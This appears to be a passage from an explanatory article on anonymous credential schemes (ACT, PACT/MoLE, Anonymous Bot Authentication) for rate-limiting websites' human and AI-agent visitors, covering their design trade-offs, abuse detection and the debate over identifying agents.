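|---|---|---|---|
| Uses from one issue | 1 | Up to N | Until the credits run out |
| Several uses at once | Yes | Yes | No |
| Site can change the allowance | No | No | Yes, at each use |
| Server time for 1,000 uses | 2.7 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| Standing at the IETF | Published standard | Abandoned | Draft by individuals |

These differences would matter to a busy website but not to a retailer that pays 100 refunds an hour, because even ACT takes the retailer less than two milliseconds per refund.

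Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and a draft expires after six months unless a new version replaces it. The February 2026 version of ACT and its companion draft, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026), were due to expire on August 17.

### Letting one site vouch to another

Privacy Pass already works where a few parties agree in advance on who issues tokens and who accepts them. Apple uses it to check that users are entitled to its private computing service without learning which user sent a request, and the search engine Kagi uses it for private searches. On the open web, the issuer's name can reveal private information about a visitor. If a shop can see that a visitor's token came from a dating site, it knows that the visitor uses that site.

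Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) are meant to solve this. Constantin (2026) reported in June, in *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*, that Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft are developing them together. The design came out of a May workshop in London. Schlesinger (2026), a Google engineer, reported that the participants' first priority was to spare users from proving themselves again at every site, and that they meant this to cover AI agents in browsers too.

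Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, set out the version submitted to the IETF. It has two kinds of organisation and two kinds of signed document:

- An **anchor** already has a relationship with the user. It could be a VPN company, an email provider or a shop where the user has an account.
- An **endorsement** is what the anchor gives a user who meets its criteria. Anchors have to ration endorsements, or they would not be scarce.
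- A **moderator** sets and enforces the rate limit for a site. It is often the site itself, but one moderator can serve many sites.
- A **credential** is what the moderator gives in exchange for an endorsement. It holds a hidden balance, as in ACT, which the moderator can raise or lower at each use.

When a browser exchanges an endorsement for a credential, it proves that the endorsement came from one of the anchors the moderator accepts, without revealing which one. The moderator records a serial number so nobody can exchange the same endorsement there twice. After that, the site learns only whether the visitor's credential satisfies its rule.

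An agent can use its user's credentials, but the site then can't tell from the credential whether the agent or the user is acting. The user bears the consequences, so if an attacker hijacks the agent, the user could lose access to every site the moderator covers. Alternatively, the company that operates the agents can act as an anchor and vouch for them, which lets sites decide separately how far to trust the agents.

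PACT was not operating on July 31, according to *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026). The IETF draft, dated July 6, is the work of its three authors and expires on January 7, 2027, unless they renew it. The IETF mailing list for discussing it does not belong to a working group. The cryptography is also undecided, since the companion draft *MoLE Protocols* (2026) defines two ways to make endorsements and three ways to make credentials.

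### A shopping agent's path

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) applies the same design to agents and crawlers. Suppose someone deploys a shopping agent to visit the retailer and several other shops.

1. The agent registers with an anchor that charges $100 and checks that a real company stands behind it. The anchor gives it an endorsement, which is an ordinary signed document.
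2. The agent visits the retailer, which asks for a credential and lists the anchors it accepts.
3. The agent sends a zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid endorsement from one of them. It also sends a serial number computed from the endorsement, the retailer's domain name and the current period, say a month.
4. The retailer checks that it hasn't seen this serial number before. It now knows which anchor vouched for the agent and that this endorsement is new this month, but not which of the anchor's clients has arrived.
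5. The retailer issues a credential with 100 credits. A search costs 1 credit and a checkout costs 10.
6. The agent makes 30 searches and one purchase, and after each it receives a new credential with the reduced balance. It ends with 60 credits, and when they run out, it has to wait until next month.
7. At the next shop, the same endorsement produces a different serial number, so the two shops can't match them.

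The last step does not yet work in every version. Rescorla and Barnes point out that the serial number in one of the MoLE protocols does not seem to depend on the moderator's name. If so, an endorsement might work only once, or two shops could recognise the same agent.

The agent's privacy also depends on how many other agents the retailer can't tell it apart from. If only three of the anchor's clients shop at the retailer, the agent has little anonymity. Its network address or the timing of its requests can also identify it, for example if it exchanges an endorsement and uses the new credential a second later. When the agent buys something, it gives the retailer a name, a delivery address and a payment card, so the scheme mainly protects what the agent does beforehand, such as comparing prices.

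Rescorla and Barnes warn that their design has had little security analysis. Their July 2026 draft expires on January 20, 2027. The IETF (2026) gave it 40 minutes on the Web Bot Auth group's July 22 agenda, as much time as it gave the rival draft on signatures that identify an agent's platform.

### Weak anchors and spare endorsements

A moderator who can't see which anchor a newcomer used has to treat all anchors alike. Suppose a messaging site wants each spam message to cost an attacker at least one cent. A phone check that costs $0.26 would justify a starting balance of 26 messages, while a $100 registration would justify 10,000. If the site can't tell which one a newcomer used, it has to start every newcomer with 26, because an attacker will always choose the cheaper anchor.

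Mozilla acknowledges this but says it affects only the starting balance, which the moderator can raise as a visitor behaves well. Rescorla and Barnes avoid the problem by letting the site see the anchor unless several anchors apply equivalent checks. The site can then set a suitable limit for each anchor's clients, but it also learns a little more about every visitor.

A person with several endorsements can get several credentials. Schlesinger and colleagues calculate an attacker's total requests as X × E, where X is the number of requests the attacker can make before the moderator revokes a credential and E is the number of endorsements the attacker holds. This is the same formula as k × N. With 50 requests for each of five endorsements, the total is 250. The moderator could lower the total to 50 by cutting X to 10, but an honest visitor with one endorsement would then get only 10 requests.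 Accepting more anchors lets in more honest people but also gives more quotas to everyone with several accounts. Rescorla and Barnes note that if registration is easy, a bot can register again.

Clients can also pool their allowances. Suppose 100 agents are each allowed 10 checkouts a day at each of 100 shops, and each agent wants to use a different shop. If they trade their unused allowances, each agent can make 1,000 checkouts a day at its chosen shop, and these will appear to come from 100 unrelated customers.

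Single-use endorsements reduce the total number of checkouts. If the anchor gives each agent three a day, each good for 10 checkouts, the 100 agents can make 3,000 checkouts in total instead of 100,000. But the agents can still use all 300 endorsements at one shop, which would then face 3,000 checkouts instead of the 1,000 allowed with reusable endorsements. Single-use endorsements are also awkward for an agent that has to visit many sites, because it needs a new one for each moderator.

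Mozilla would let a visitor with no endorsement get a credential in the usual ways, such as solving a CAPTCHA or opening an account, so that nobody is worse off than today. But Mozilla also says bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do. If a site keeps this route open, it has to give those who use it a very small balance, or attackers will use it instead of paying for endorsements. Closing the route would shut out everyone who can't get an endorsement from any anchor.

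### Finding abuse among unlinkable visits

Many attacks can be detected only from a pattern across requests. Researchers found 29 password-guessing campaigns at two universities by grouping similar logins, and Anthropic recognised distillation when variations of one prompt arrived from hundreds of accounts. A site can't group requests by credential if the credentials are unlinkable. It can still use network addresses and the content of requests, as Rescorla and Barnes point out, but they concede that credential stuffing becomes harder to detect. Their scheme also can't support a list of banned bots or an audit of what a particular bot has done.

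Timing makes this worse, because a moderator can lower a balance only while the visitor is presenting the credential. If a shop discovers three weeks later that a review was fake, it can delete the review but can't find the credential used to post it. The stored balance therefore helps against misbehaviour that the site recognises at once, such as a burst of failed logins, but much less against anything that takes an investigation.

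The designers' answer is to measure anchors instead of users. Mozilla proposes a method called Prio, which adds up reports without revealing any single one. Suppose a site considers two requests abusive, and one of them came from a visitor endorsed by a certain anchor. That visitor's report is 1 and the other's is 0. Each browser splits its report into two random-looking numbers and sends them to different servers:

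| | First server | Second server | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor endorsed by the anchor | 812 | −811 | 1 |
| Other visitor | −305 | 305 | 0 |
| Total | 507 | −506 | 1 |

The servers publish only their totals, 507 and −506. These add up to 1, so one of the two abusive requests came through this anchor, but the totals don't reveal which one. A site can stop accepting an anchor with a bad score.

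This would deal with an anchor that endorses almost anyone. It works less well against a good anchor with a few bad clients, because dropping the anchor also shuts out its honest clients. The method is also the least finished part of the design. In the July draft by Schlesinger and colleagues, the section on feedback about anchors contains only a note to discuss it later.

A stolen anchor key would be even harder to contain. The thief could make unlimited endorsements, and every moderator that accepts the anchor would exchange them for credentials. Moderators can't see which anchor an endorsement came from, so they would notice a surge of newcomers but wouldn't know which anchor to drop until they could identify it from the scores.

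### Who gets to vouch

If hardware were the only source of scarcity, device makers would be gatekeepers. PACT lets any organisation that knows its users act as an anchor. Each site chooses its moderator, and each moderator chooses its anchors. A new anchor can therefore start without anyone's permission, though it still has to persuade moderators to accept it.

Practical pressures still favour a small number of anchors. Rescorla and Barnes want a bot to need only a few endorsements for most of the web, and they think the worst outcome would be for bots to keep meeting sites that demand another anchor. Sites can most easily avoid that by accepting the same few large anchors. A cautious site will also prefer an anchor with a long record, which a new anchor can't have. Schlesinger and colleagues see a similar pressure towards a few moderators, because a moderator that serves more sites sees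 more of each client's behaviour and its decisions carry more weight. They reply that moderators can't discriminate between users by source when anchors are hidden, and that scoring anchors would make it safer to try new ones, though the scores depend on the unfinished feedback system.

CBINEWS's *Cloudflare联手主流浏览器，帮网站区分欢迎与不受欢迎的访客* (2026) notes that PACT divides traffic into welcome and unwelcome, and warns that it could become a barrier that people have to negotiate with publishers to get past. It also points out that the tokens don't stop sites from recognising browsers in other ways, so a site could accept the tokens and still track its visitors.

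### The case for naming the agent

Alternatively, an agent can identify itself openly, as platforms do with Web Bot Auth signatures. A site can then keep a record of each platform's behaviour, contact whoever is responsible and block one platform without affecting the rest. It can also act on what it discovers weeks later. In the minutes of a November 2025 meeting (IETF, 2025), the engineer Martin Thomson describes the aim as reputation, which would let sites offer better service to bots they trust. Companies that run crawlers also have a weaker claim to privacy than people who browse.

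Others at that meeting were unconvinced, and one participant, Kevin O'Connor, expected the overall effect on the web to be negative. Rescorla and Barnes give reasons to expect harm. A shop that can identify bots can block the ones that compare its prices with a competitor's. A property site can block researchers who test it for housing discrimination, and sites can also block bots that track law enforcement. Sites would block these bots for what they find out, even if the bots stay well within any reasonable rate limit. An anonymous credential prevents this, because a site can't single out these bots without blocking everyone their anchor vouches for.

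The disagreement depends partly on what the agent is doing. Reading a page does little harm, so a site loses little by accepting an anonymous credential and counting the requests. Anonymity also protects the user, since what a person reads can be sensitive. A refund is tied to an order and a payment card, so the retailer already knows who the customer is. It also needs to be able to trace the refund later, so it should count it against the limits for that customer and order. Anonymous credentials are most useful to the retailer for searches and price checks, where it now has little besides a network address to tell users apart.

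The hardest cases are actions that can do serious harm but that people have good reason to take anonymously, such as posting accusations or asking an AI model about security flaws. A site can limit how many of these actions each credential allows and refuse to renew a credential when the abuse is obvious. If the site also wants to be able to trace a harmful post to a person, someone has to keep a record that identifies the poster, and users have to trust whoever keeps it.
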